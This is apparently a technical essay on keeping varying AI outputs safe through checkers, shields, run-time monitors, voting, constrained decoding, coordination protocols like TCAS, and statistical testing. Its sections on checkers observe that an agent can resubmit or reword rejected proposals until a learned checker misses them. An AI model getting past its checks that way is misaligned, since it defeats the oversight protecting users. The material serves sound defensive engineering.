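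However, the simulation drew each error independently. In recordings of real approaches, the errors stayed correlated for about three seconds. At six pictures a second, a minute of flight gives 360 estimates, but they contain only about as much information as 20 independent ones. Averaging them would therefore shrink the random error by a factor of about 4.5, rather than the 19 expected from 360 independent estimates. This kind of filter also can't remove an error that is in the same direction in every picture. The team left one runway out of the simulation's error figures because the estimates there had a consistent bias that would have shifted the calculated descent path vertically.

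A tracker therefore works well against random differences between runs, which tend to average out, but poorly when the network is wrong about a particular object or place.

### A checker that accepts or rejects

A checker either lets a proposal through or blocks it. Let u be the share of proposals that are unsafe, m the share of unsafe proposals that the checker misses, and r the share of safe proposals that it wrongly rejects. The unsafe share of accepted outputs is then

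um / (um + (1 − u)(1 − r))

Suppose 1% of proposals are unsafe, and the checker misses 2% of those and wrongly rejects 5% of the safe ones. Out of a million proposals, 10,000 are unsafe, and the checker accepts 200 of them along with 940,500 safe ones. About 0.021% of accepted outputs are unsafe, which is about 1/47 of the rate among all proposals.

For a hard input, half the proposals might be unsafe. Out of a million proposals, the checker would then accept 10,000 unsafe ones and 475,000 safe ones, so 2.1% of accepted outputs would be unsafe. That is nearly a hundred times the previous rate, even though the checker's error rates haven't changed. A buyer who knows only the checker's miss rate therefore can't tell how safe the accepted outputs will be.

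The landing system has a checker that blocks input pictures unlike those in the network's training data, such as ones without a runway. At the setting Daedalean and the FAA chose, the checker accepted 96.4% of the valid pictures in the test, and 98.6% of the pictures it accepted were valid. A looser setting accepted 99.1% of the valid pictures, but only 87.6% of the pictures it accepted were valid. The examples of wrongly rejected pictures all showed runways that were hard to see, very far away or very close. Wrong rejections are therefore likely to cluster during a difficult approach, when the pilot most needs the system.

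### Trying again after a rejection

A system that samples can make another proposal when the checker rejects one. Retrying makes it more likely that some answer is accepted, but it doesn't make accepted answers safer. The odds are the same for each new proposal, so on the hard input, 2.1% of accepted outputs are unsafe whether the checker accepts the first proposal or the tenth.

The chance that a request ends in an unsafe output actually goes up, because fewer requests end without any output:

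| Hard input | One proposal | Up to three | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe output takes effect | 47.5% | 84.6% | 97.9% |
| Unsafe output takes effect | 1.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| Nothing passes | 51.5% | 13.7% | 0% |

Retrying can also raise the share of accepted outputs that are unsafe across all requests. Suppose that 98% of inputs never lead to an unsafe proposal, the other 2% are hard inputs like this one, and 1% of all first proposals are unsafe. With one proposal per request, 0.021% of accepted outputs are unsafe, as before. With unlimited retries, every hard input eventually gets an accepted output, and the figure rises to 0.041%. The single-proposal system was safer partly because it often gave no answer to the hard inputs.

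For some inputs, the model can't produce a safe proposal, because the task is impossible or beyond the model's ability. Any proposal that passes the filter is then unsafe, and the chance that one passes grows with each attempt. If the filter misses 2% of unsafe proposals, that chance is about 6% after three attempts and just over 50% after 35.

This is why a filter needs a limit on retries and a fallback, a known safe action to take when no output passes. Three rejections in a row also suggest that the input is hard. In the mixture above, an easy input gets three in a row about once in 8,000 requests and a hard one about once in seven, so roughly 96% of the requests that reach this point are hard. A customer-support agent can pass such a request to a person. The right fallback for an aircraft in flight is much less obvious, and someone has to work it out in advance.

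These figures assume that attempts are independent. Greedy decoding on a repeatable server would produce the same proposal each time and get the same rejection. Many agents also receive the reason for the rejection, which may help them fix the fault or lead them to repeat it in a form the checker misses. Generating many proposals and keeping the highest-scoring one is riskier still, because the top scores may come from rule-breaking runs, as they did in the flight-delay experiment.

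### Moving to the nearest safe action

A filter can change an unsafe action instead of rejecting it. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2018) developed one such filter, called a shield, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. The shield is a program that engineers compute in advance from a formal safety rule and a simplified model of the environment. It leaves safe actions alone and replaces unsafe ones.

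The shield has to take future steps into account. Suppose a tank holds 100 litres, and its valve, once open, stays open for three seconds and lets in up to 2 litres a second. At 95 litres the tank isn't overflowing, but opening the valve could add 6 litres before the valve could close. The shield therefore has to block "open" at any level above 94 litres.

For actions that vary continuously, such as speed or steering, engineers often use a control barrier function. This is a number h that is positive when the system is safe and zero at the edge of safety. The filter solves a small optimisation problem many times a second:

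choose the u that minimises (u − u_proposed)², subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

The condition lets h fall no faster than α times its current value. Suppose a robot is driving towards a wall, h is its distance from the wall in metres, u is its speed, and α is 0.5 per second. Its speed in metres a second can then be at most half its distance. At 4 metres the limit is 2 metres a second, and at 1 metre it is 0.5, so the robot keeps slowing down and never hits the wall. If a neural network outputs 2.4 metres a second in one run and 3.1 in another when the robot is 4 metres away, the filter reduces both to 2, but it would leave an output of 1.5 unchanged.

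The filter removes variation in this example, but filters can also amplify it. Suppose the robot can pass an obstacle on either side, and the network proposes steering 1 degree left in one run and 1 degree right in the next. The filter may change these to the nearest safe actions, 20 degrees left and 20 degrees right. Both avoid the obstacle, but anyone nearby would find the robot hard to predict.

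The guarantee also depends on accurate measurements and an accurate model of the robot. If the sensor reads 4 metres when the wall is 1 metre away, the filter allows 2 metres a second, and at that speed the robot hits the wall half a second later. The simple rule above assumes that the robot can change speed instantly, so a heavy robot would need a stricter rule that accounts for how quickly it can brake. Where several limits apply, there may be no action that satisfies them all, so the filter needs a fallback, as a checker does.

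### Handing control to a simpler system

A monitor can also take control away from the learned system. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), Lui Sha described the Simplex architecture, which pairs a complex, high-performance controller with a simple one that engineers can verify. The complex controller normally runs the machine. A monitor checks the machine's state and switches to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state from which that controller couldn't keep it safe.

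The switch therefore has to happen well before anything goes wrong. Suppose an aircraft is taxiing at 10 metres a second, the monitor and the brakes take one second to respond, and the aircraft then slows by 2 metres a second every second. It travels 10 metres before braking starts and another 10²/(2 × 2) = 25 metres while braking, so the monitor has to act at least 35 metres from the end of the taxiway. If a wet surface makes the brakes half as effective, the distance rises to 60 metres, and a monitor set to act at 35 metres would be too late.

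Aviation engineers call this kind of arrangement run-time assurance. Cima and colleagues describe an experimental taxiing system in which a neural network finds the runway centreline. A monitor can stop the aircraft if satellite and inertial navigation show it straying too far, if a conventional vision program disagrees strongly with the network, or if the picture is unlike the training data. The designers didn't rely on the last test for safety, because it also used a neural network.

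Cima and colleagues doubt that this approach works in general. Braking is a simple recovery for a taxiing aircraft or a car, but a runway or a motorway may be a dangerous place to stop. A monitor may have to be as complex as the main system to recognise danger, in which case they would rather put the effort into the main system. The switch can also introduce new faults. Even a perfect monitor only detects failures, so a system that hands over every ten minutes may be safe but of little use.

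In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that testing alone can't justify very high confidence, and that nobody understands the inner workings of learned components well enough to provide the rest. They would therefore trust those components as little as possible and surround them with simpler guards. Templates for safety arguments by Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) divide the guarding among an environmental guard, a health guard and a behaviour guard, each of which can trigger a recovery action.

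The two positions overlap. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a guard for a self-driving car usually needs AI to perceive the other vehicles, and Cima and colleagues accept run-time assurance where a simple monitor and a safe recovery exist. The practical question is whether a given task has both.

### When is checking easier than solving?

A checker helps most when testing a solution is much easier than finding one. Suppose an air traffic system has to choose one of five manoeuvres for each of 20 aircraft. There are 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, possible plans. To check one, a program predicts the 20 paths and calculates the distance between each of the 190 pairs of aircraft. This is ordinary geometry and doesn't depend on how the system arrived at the plan, but it does require accurate positions and a reasonable allowance for wind and slow pilot responses. Formal proofs are even easier to check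 because they involve no physical measurements.

Many tasks for software agents are only partly checkable. A short program can check that a refund doesn't exceed the price of the order, but it can't check whether the customer is telling the truth about a broken kettle.

With perception, checking can be as hard as the original task. To check a report that there are no aircraft ahead, a program has to be able to detect aircraft. An independent sensor sometimes avoids this problem. Airliners carry equipment that locates other aircraft by exchanging radio signals with them, which requires no image recognition. But it misses aircraft without compatible equipment, which are the ones the camera system is meant to find. Cima and colleagues also point out that a false detection is easier to check than a missed aircraft, because the system can show the pilot an enlarged picture of what it detected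 but has no comparable picture to prove that the sky is empty.

Open-ended advice poses a different problem, because nobody can write a complete test for good medical or legal advice. Developers often have another language model judge the answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that when one model graded others by comparing their answers with its own, it overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their correct answers as wrong when its own were wrong.

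A learned checker may also give different verdicts on the same proposal. If it misses 2% of unsafe proposals, running it three times and requiring unanimous approval would cut that to 8 in a million, provided its misses are random and independent across runs. Repeating the check wouldn't help if it misses the same proposals every time. But when misses are random, an agent that can keep resubmitting a rejected proposal will eventually get it through. Saving the checker's verdict and applying it to every identical proposal prevents this.

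When a guard has to use AI, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding simpler or different guards around it until the last layer is conventional software. In a support agent, for example, a language model might judge whether a refund is justified, while a fixed rule blocks any refund above £200 even if the model approves it.

### What a majority vote can do

Voting needs no checker at all. The operator collects several answers and uses the one that more than half of them share. If each of five independent answers is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

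10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The three terms are the probabilities of getting exactly three, four and five right answers. They add up to 0.94 when p = 0.8, so voting removes most of the errors, but only 0.32 when p = 0.4, so voting is less reliable than a single answer. The French mathematician Condorcet worked out the general result in 1785. Adding independent voters brings the majority closer to always being right if each voter is right more than half the time, and closer to always being wrong if each is right less than half the time.

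When the votes are repeated runs of one model, the chance that each vote is right depends on the input. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time on half of its inputs and 40% of the time on the rest, for an average of 60%. A majority vote over five runs raises the average only to 63%. Five independent voters who were each right 60% of the time on every input would reach 68%.

The formula also assumes that when most answers are wrong, they agree with one another. If the errors are spread across hundreds of possible wrong answers, the right answer can be the most common with only 40% of the votes. Voting is therefore more promising for numerical answers than for yes-or-no decisions, provided that the errors are spread out in this way.

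Voting works badly when many solutions are acceptable. Suppose that five runs produce plans for the two aircraft on crossing tracks. Two propose delaying A, two propose delaying B, and one proposes that A climb. All five plans are safe, but none has a majority. If the software instead votes separately on each instruction, "delay A" and "delay B" each lose by three votes to two, and "A climbs" loses by four to one. The software then does nothing, and the aircraft collide. Checking the complete plans and carrying out any one that passes works better for such a task.

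### Do separate systems make separate mistakes?

Using different systems as voters should make their errors more independent. John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of this idea with conventional software in 1986. Students at two American universities worked separately to write 27 programs from one specification, for deciding whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson ran all of them on a million inputs. Six programs never failed, and each of the others was right on more than 99% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if their failures were independent, and eight failed together on two of those inputs.

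Their failure counts also show that voting would have made failures much rarer. The average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while a majority vote among three randomly chosen programs would have failed on about 37. If the programs had failed independently, the figure would have been about one, but the programmers tended to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem. An engineer who assumed independence would have thought the voting system more than 30 times safer than it was.

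Language models share much more than a specification, including a lot of their training data. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. To express how much independent information a panel provides, Kohli used the formula

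n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this comes to 2.18 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. These results may somewhat overstate the problem, because people disagreed about many of the items, and a defensible reading shared by the models would count as a shared error. But Kohli found almost the same number of effective votes, 2.0, on a different task in which the models chose the better of two responses.

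Other studies also found that models make correlated errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models' forecasts had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas 0.1 to 0.3 is typical among human forecasters. By Kohli's formula, three such forecasts are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, so a checker that could reliably pick out the right answer would have done much better than the vote.

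*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that when two models on one public leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. This agreement was higher for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

Choosing models from different companies helps a little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate is

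p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose one checker accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%. Both would accept 0.5% of false claims if their errors were independent, but about 2.5% if their errors had a correlation of 0.3. In one of the team's comparisons, pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another, the rate of shared errors rose slightly. A buyer would probably do better to choose the two most accurate checkers than to insist on two from different families.

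Correlations between pairs of systems also don't show how often all the systems fail together, which is the worst case. Suppose three systems each fail on half of all inputs, and no two of them have correlated errors. All three might fail together on a quarter of the inputs or on none, and the pairwise correlations would be the same. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured joint failures directly and found that all 67 models tested failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, about twice as many as their pairwise correlations implied, so no method that picks one of the models' answers could have exceeded 94.8% accuracy. The estimate rests on only 17 problems, and a mistake in the answer key would also look like a unanimous failure, but the result shows why an engineer should count joint failures instead of inferring them from pairs.

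The safest kind of diversity probably comes from using different methods or sources of information. A radar and a camera can both miss an aircraft, but seldom for the same reason. Two language models, however, have often learned the same misconception from the same texts.

### Disagreement as a warning

Disagreement between runs can be good evidence that something is wrong, even if agreement is weak evidence that an answer is right. An operator can therefore use an answer only when all the runs agree, and otherwise use the fallback. Suppose there are two possible answers and five independent runs, each right 80% of the time. All five agree in about a third of cases, and only one in a thousand of those unanimous answers is wrong. If each run is right 40% of the time, 88% of unanimous answers are wrong.

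For free text, the difficulty is deciding what counts as agreement, because correct answers can differ in wording. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measured disagreement between meanings instead. As *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* explains, the software samples several answers to the same question and uses a language-inference model to group those that mean the same thing. It then calculates the entropy of the groups:

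H = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c

Here p_c is the share of answers in group c. Suppose software asks a model ten times what year a bridge opened. If all ten answers give 1932 in different words, there is one group and the entropy is 0. If five give 1932, three give 1934 and two give 1937, the entropy is about 1.5 bits, and the software can withhold the answer. Across several kinds of question, this entropy detected errors better than the model's token probabilities did, because token probabilities also change with harmless differences in wording.

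The method depends on variation between answers, so it can't work with greedy decoding or a fixed seed on a repeatable server. It also requires generating ten answers instead of one, and the learned model that groups them can make mistakes.

Farquhar and colleagues aimed to detect only confabulations, their term for wrong answers that are also arbitrary. This excludes consistent errors, such as a false date that a model has learned and will give every time. *An Information–Theoretic Model of Abduction for Detecting Hallucinations in Explanations* (2026) makes a similar point about explanations, which can be confident and low in entropy but still invalid.

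Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, shows how common such errors can be. In the study, 53 people each sampled models 50 times per question. Some were graduate-level science questions with four fixed options, which make answers easy to group by meaning. In 77% of cases, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was about as accurate overall, but its samples agreed less often, and its high-agreement answers were wrong 36% of the time.

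GPT-4.1 is an old model, and these questions were hard for it, so current systems would make fewer errors on them. Higher agreement went with higher accuracy for every model and set of questions that Ding tested, though the link was weak. An operator can reasonably use disagreement to decide which cases to send to a person. But if the operator had accepted the rest of GPT-4.1's answers to these questions unchecked, almost half of those answers would have been wrong.

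## How do procedures and protocols keep varying decisions compatible?

An output filter judges one output at a time, so a filter that blocks any refund above £200 would accept ten refunds of £150 to the same customer. A limit on the customer's total refunds would stop this, but only if the software records what it has already paid. Such a limit is a protocol constraint, meaning a rule of format, order, permission or coordination that restricts which outputs can take effect and when. Protocol constraints exist to prevent dangerous combinations of decisions that are each acceptable alone, as with the crossing aircraft.

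### A restricted vocabulary

Pilots and air traffic controllers coordinate using standard phrases so that they don't misunderstand each other. When TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on airliners, directs a pilot to deviate from the controller's instructions, the pilot reports this with the aircraft's callsign and the words "TCAS RA", and the controller replies "Roger". EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), a handbook from the European air traffic organisation, tells pilots not to report whether they are climbing or descending, because the direction may change during the encounter.

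Software tolerates malformed messages less well than people do, and language models sometimes produce them. Yagubyan excluded one model from the study of office tasks because more than 15% of its tool requests were malformed.

Constrained decoding prevents malformed output. An engineer writes a grammar, a formal set of rules that defines which texts are valid. Before the model picks each token, the software works out which tokens the grammar allows next and masks the others, which means setting their probabilities to zero. It then scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1:

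q_i = p_i / Z if the grammar allows token i, and q_i = 0 otherwise

Here p_i is the model's own probability for token i, and Z is the total probability of all the allowed tokens. In the toy example of the support agent at temperature 1, a grammar might rule out "deny request". That removes the 1.9% chance of a denial, so Z is 0.981 and the chance of looking up the order rises from 63.7% to 64.9%. The agent's next step still varies among the other three options.

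The same method works for typed tool calls, in which each field of a request accepts only one kind of value. A refund amount might have to be a whole number of pence between 1 and 20,000. This rules out "forty pounds", but it doesn't stop the agent from refunding £140 for a £40 kettle. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) calls this "wrong answer, valid schema", where the schema is the definition of the fields.

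Masking can also hide an error that would otherwise be caught. Suppose a customer is owed half the price, but the form accepts only "refund full" and "escalate case". The model gives "refund" a 90% probability as the first word and "escalate" 10%. After "refund", it would write "partial" 99% of the time and "full" 1% of the time. After "escalate", it always writes "case". Without a mask, it usually writes "refund partial", which the payment software rejects. With a mask, it still starts with "refund" 90% of the time, but can then add only "full". The customer therefore gets a full refund in 90% of runs, compared with 0.9% without the mask.

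*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) explains that the mask checks only the next token and does not account for how likely the rest of the output is. Sampling from the model's probabilities for complete valid outputs would produce "refund full" only about 8% of the time. Doing this exactly is too hard for realistic grammars, so researchers use approximations. They can also train the model to fit the grammar. *GrammarRL* (2026) reports that this training improved greedy decoding with a mask by an average of 9.8 points across three tasks. In this example, though, the best remedy is to add "refund partial" to the form.

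### Does a fixed format make answers worse?

*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) cites three studies in which strict format rules reduced performance by 10% to 30%. Lee's team tested whether the mask caused the drop or just the request for a particular format. They gave six open-weight models problems in mathematics, science and logic, and asked for the answers in formats such as JSON, a common way of writing data for software. The request alone lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and the mask lowered it by another 1.6. Most of the loss disappeared when the models answered in ordinary text and then put the answer into the required format.

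Three of the four closed models tested lost little or nothing when asked for a format. But one of those three, GPT-5.4-nano, lost 59 points on the mathematics problems when a mask enforced XML, another data format. An operator should therefore test the model with the specific format it will use.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that a mask can't make a model less accurate if the prompt and the required format stay the same. If the grammar allows the correct answer, its probability under the mask is

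q(correct answer) = p(correct answer) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_n)

where Z₁ to Z_n are the values of Z at each step of that answer. None of them can exceed 1, so the probability can't fall. If "escalate case" had been the correct answer in the refund example, its probability would have stayed at 10%.

The proof is correct, but it takes the model's reasoning as given, so it doesn't cover a mask that also restricts that reasoning. It also counts all wrong answers as equally bad, though a malformed request that the payment software rejects is much less harmful than a valid request for the wrong amount.

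A mask can improve accuracy when engineers know something about the answer. In one of Nguyen's experiments, models had to join the last letters of four names, and the mask allowed only four-letter answers. This raised the accuracy of the small model Qwen3-1.7B from 60.7% to 66.1%, using the same written reasoning. But masking can be slow. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) reports that small models took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long with masking on one set of school mathematics problems, though masking did not slow them on a harder set.

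### Keeping to a plan

Valid messages can still contradict one another over time. Suppose an aircraft has 60 seconds to get 1,000 feet above or below another. At 1,500 feet a minute, the climb or descent takes 40 seconds, and the pilot needs 10 seconds to respond to each new instruction. A planner runs every five seconds and picks "climb" or "descend" at random.

| Time | Instruction | Time left | Time needed |
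|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Climb | 60 seconds | 50 seconds |
| 5 seconds | Descend | 55 seconds | 50 seconds |
| 10 seconds | Climb | 50 seconds | 50 seconds |
| 15 seconds | Descend | 45 seconds | 50 seconds |

After 15 seconds the aircraft is still flying level, because no instruction has lasted long enough for the pilot to act on it. Any of the first three instructions would have worked if the planner had kept to it. A filter that checked each instruction separately would have accepted all three and detected the problem only at the fourth, when it was too late to start again.

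A system that replans often can keep its decisions compatible by sticking to each solution it issues unless a stated condition permits a change. Agent Mallard, a rule-based air traffic program, replans every few seconds. Once it has moved an aircraft to the right to avoid another, later plans may move that aircraft further right but not back to the left until the two have passed each other. Kent and colleagues apply the rule separately to sideways and vertical movement, so the program can still change the aircraft's altitude in the meantime.

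They also tie most instructions to events instead of clock times. For example, an aircraft rejoins its route when it is more than 5 nautical miles from the other aircraft, rather than at 14:23. If wind slows the aircraft, the plan stays valid and the program is less likely to need to change it.

A simpler form of commitment uses different thresholds for switching something on and off. TCAS doesn't tell pilots to climb or descend when they are within about 1,000 feet of the ground. If the limit were 1,000 feet in both directions, an aircraft flying over hills at about that height could gain and lose its protection every few seconds. The limit is therefore 1,100 feet for a climbing aircraft and 900 feet for a descending one.

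### One up, one down

Committing to a plan keeps one party's decisions consistent, but two parties can still commit to incompatible plans. As in the crossing example, two approaching aircraft that each choose at random whether to climb or descend will make incompatible choices half the time, when both climb or both descend.

TCAS prevents this with a few simple rules. It is conventional software, not a learned system, and works independently of ground controllers. If a unit predicts a dangerous encounter, it issues a resolution advisory (an instruction to the pilot to climb, descend or limit vertical speed), typically 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest.

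In most encounters, one unit detects the danger slightly before the other. Suppose aircraft A's unit is first. It checks whether B has sent a message about its planned maneuver, finds none, and chooses the direction that best suits the positions of the two aircraft, say up. It then sends B a message at least once a second that prohibits B from passing above A. B's unit has already received this restriction when it detects the danger, so it has to choose down. Each unit separately chooses how fast its own aircraft should climb or descend.

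Occasionally, both units detect the danger at the same time and both choose up before either receives the other's message. Each aircraft has a unique 24-bit radio address, and the unit with the higher address must reverse its choice. The other must keep its own, because if both reversed, their choices would conflict again.

A choice may also stop working because the other aircraft moves unexpectedly. The unit with the lower address may then reverse its advisory, and the other must then reverse its own. Generally, only one reversal is allowed per encounter, so the two can't keep switching back and forth.

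EUROCONTROL notes that the term "coordination" is slightly misleading, because the units send each other their choices and don't negotiate. The rules therefore work no matter how each unit makes its first choice. Four companies make the equipment in slightly different versions, but *Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS)* reports that all use the same coordination logic. Even if a unit made its first choice at random, the aircraft would still end up with opposite advisories, although one might have to cross the other's level unnecessarily.

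### Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger plane flying from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing 757 cargo plane above the German town of Überlingen. All 71 people on the two planes died, according to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*.

TCAS correctly issued a descend advisory to the 757 and a climb advisory to the Tupolev. But the controller in Zurich had told the Tupolev's crew to descend, and they kept descending after the climb advisory while the 757 also descended. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the 757's crew followed their advisory and told the controller about it, while the Tupolev's crew didn't report theirs.

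The controller's instruction might have prevented the collision if the 757 had stayed level, and the two TCAS advisories would have prevented it if both crews had followed them. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS.

The crews had no clear rule about which plan took priority. According to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, the TCAS pilots' guide described the system as a "back-up" to air traffic control, which pilots could reasonably read as putting the controller first. The Aviation Safety Network records that German accident investigators found the regulations on TCAS "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory". The investigators also criticised the air navigation company for letting a controller work alone at night. In November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization changed its rules so that a TCAS advisory takes precedence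 over a controller's instruction.

Today, pilots must follow an advisory even if it contradicts the controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once the pilot reports the advisory, the controller must not try to change the flight path of either aircraft. If the controller still gives a conflicting instruction, the pilot answers "Unable, TCAS RA". The controller may not know about an advisory until the pilot reports it. Some countries have reduced this delay by automatically sending advisories to the controller's screen.

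Following the protocol halfway can be worse than having no protocol. If a pilot ignores a climb advisory and descends, the unit on board keeps sending the other aircraft an instruction not to pass above. The other aircraft's unit can then only advise a descent, which is the direction the first aircraft is already moving. A later version of TCAS lets a unit reverse its advisory in some of these cases, even when the address rule would forbid it. The same problem could arise between two software agents that have divided a job if an operator privately gives one a different instruction.

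### Paying a refund only once

Software agents have a similar problem with their own earlier actions. Suppose an agent asks a payment service to refund £40. The service pays, but its reply gets lost, so the agent can't tell whether the payment went through. If the agent tries again, the customer may be paid twice, and if it doesn't, the customer may get nothing.

The usual solution is to attach an identifier to the request. The payment service saves the identifier with the result. If the same identifier arrives again, the service returns the saved result without making another payment, so the agent can safely retry any number of times.

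When a language model makes the requests, ordinary software should create the identifier before the model starts work, for example "case 204, refund 1", and attach it to every attempt. Some systems instead detect duplicates by comparing the text of requests, but a model may write "refund for broken kettle" the first time and "kettle arrived damaged, money back" the second. In Yagubyan's tests, agreement on such details was 0.72 for clear tasks and 0.52 for vague ones. Comparing texts would therefore miss many duplicates, and so would comparing identifiers that the model makes up anew for each attempt.

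A few details determine whether this works:

- The service has to record the identifier and the payment in a single step. Otherwise a crash between the two could still lead to a second payment.
- If a retry has the same identifier but a different amount, the service should reject it and alert someone.
- The identifier mustn't cover too much. If it consists only of the order number, a customer who returns two items from one order will get only one refund.

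Identifiers stop duplicate payments but not a wrong first payment. Permissions can limit the damage from one. For example, they might let an agent look up any order but pay only the customer who placed it, up to a daily total. Ordinary software has to enforce these limits, because an instruction in the prompt only makes a violation less likely.

For larger sums, the operator can require an employee's approval. Suppose the agent proposes a refund of £900 and an employee approves it. If the agent then generates the payment request again, the amount may differ from the one the employee approved. The software should instead save the proposed request and send that exact copy after approval.

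Pilots and controllers confirm spoken instructions by read-back. The controller tells a pilot to climb to a certain level, the pilot repeats the level, and the controller checks that it matches. This catches an instruction that the pilot misheard, but the read-back can still match if the controller chose the wrong level.

### What the rules cost

The most obvious drawback is delay. If an employee needs two minutes to check a refund, 1,000 refunds take more than 33 hours of work, so most operators would want to check only the large or unusual ones. In an aircraft, a delay of even a second or two matters. EUROCONTROL expects pilots to start responding to a first advisory within five seconds and to a reversal within two and a half, and these response times are a large part of the time available in a late encounter.

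Commitment also limits Mallard's later options. If Mallard has moved an aircraft to the right and a third aircraft then appears there, moving it left might be the best solution, but the program can't consider that until the restriction ends. When its search finds no safe plan, it sends both aircraft to unoccupied levels and alerts the human controllers. Kent's team counts every use of this fallback as a failure.

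Rules that make one party wait for another can cause deadlock. Suppose two agents are each arranging a replacement kettle, and only one kettle and one delivery slot are left. One agent reserves the kettle and waits for the slot, while the other reserves the slot and waits for the kettle. Both are following the rules, but neither customer gets a kettle. If every agent must reserve the kettle before the slot, one agent gets both and the other learns immediately that no kettles are left.

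A time limit on reservations is less reliable because two identical deterministic agents would give up and try again at the same time, blocking each other again. Some randomness helps here. If each agent waits a random whole number of seconds from 1 to 10 before trying again, there is only a 10% chance that both pick the same number. Giving one agent priority, as TCAS does with its addresses, eliminates that risk.

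The hardest cases are those the designers didn't foresee or couldn't cover. TCAS misses any aircraft without a working transponder to answer its signals. When several aircraft are involved, it coordinates with each separately, although such encounters account for less than 1% of advisories. An advisory can also conflict with another cockpit warning. Pilots therefore follow a fixed order of priority, in which stall, wind shear and ground warnings come before TCAS, and TCAS comes before the controller. An operator who gives an agent several sets of rules also needs to rank them in advance, or the agent may rank them differently from one run to the next.

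## How much testing supports a claim about outcomes?

Filters and procedures make unacceptable outcomes rarer, but measuring how rare requires running the system repeatedly and counting the failures. A single successful run is weak evidence, because an agent that pays the wrong refund 30% of the time still has a 70% chance of passing a single test.

Let p(x) be the chance of an unacceptable outcome on input x. The outcome can vary between runs of the same input, and p(x) varies between inputs. Rerunning an input measures how much its outcome varies, as pass^k does for a task, but measuring how much p(x) varies requires testing new inputs.

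Differences between answers to the same prompt can be enough to mislead a tester. *The Instability of Safety* reports that, for the model Llama 3.1 8B, the majority verdict from three runs of a prompt matched the majority verdict from 20 runs 95% of the time. But a majority verdict is a lenient standard, since a prompt that gets a harmful answer in 2 of 20 runs still counts as safe.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave the same model 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get around its safety training. With greedy decoding, the model gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

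### What a clean record shows

Suppose a system passes n tests in a row. If each test is independent and has the same chance p of failure, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get an upper bound on p, find the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n trials without a failure, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on its failure rate at about 3/n. A bound of 1 in 10,000 therefore requires about 30,000 trials without a failure. The approximation is slightly too high for small tests. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned systems that control robots, gives exact bounds of 13.9% after 20 such trials and 5.8% after 50, where the rule gives 15% and 6%. Doctors use the same rule to bound the rate of side effects that no patient in a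 drug trial has had.

The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above 1 in 10,000, fewer than 5% of such tests would show no failures. It doesn't follow that the rate has a 95% probability of being lower, because that probability also depends on what the tester knew beforehand.

The tester also has to fix the number of trials in advance and report all of them. One failure raises the numerator from 3 to about 4.7, so the same bound takes about 47,000 trials. If the tester discarded each failed batch of 30,000 and started again, the chance of getting a batch with no failures within 14 tries would be better than even, even if the true failure rate were exactly 1 in 10,000.

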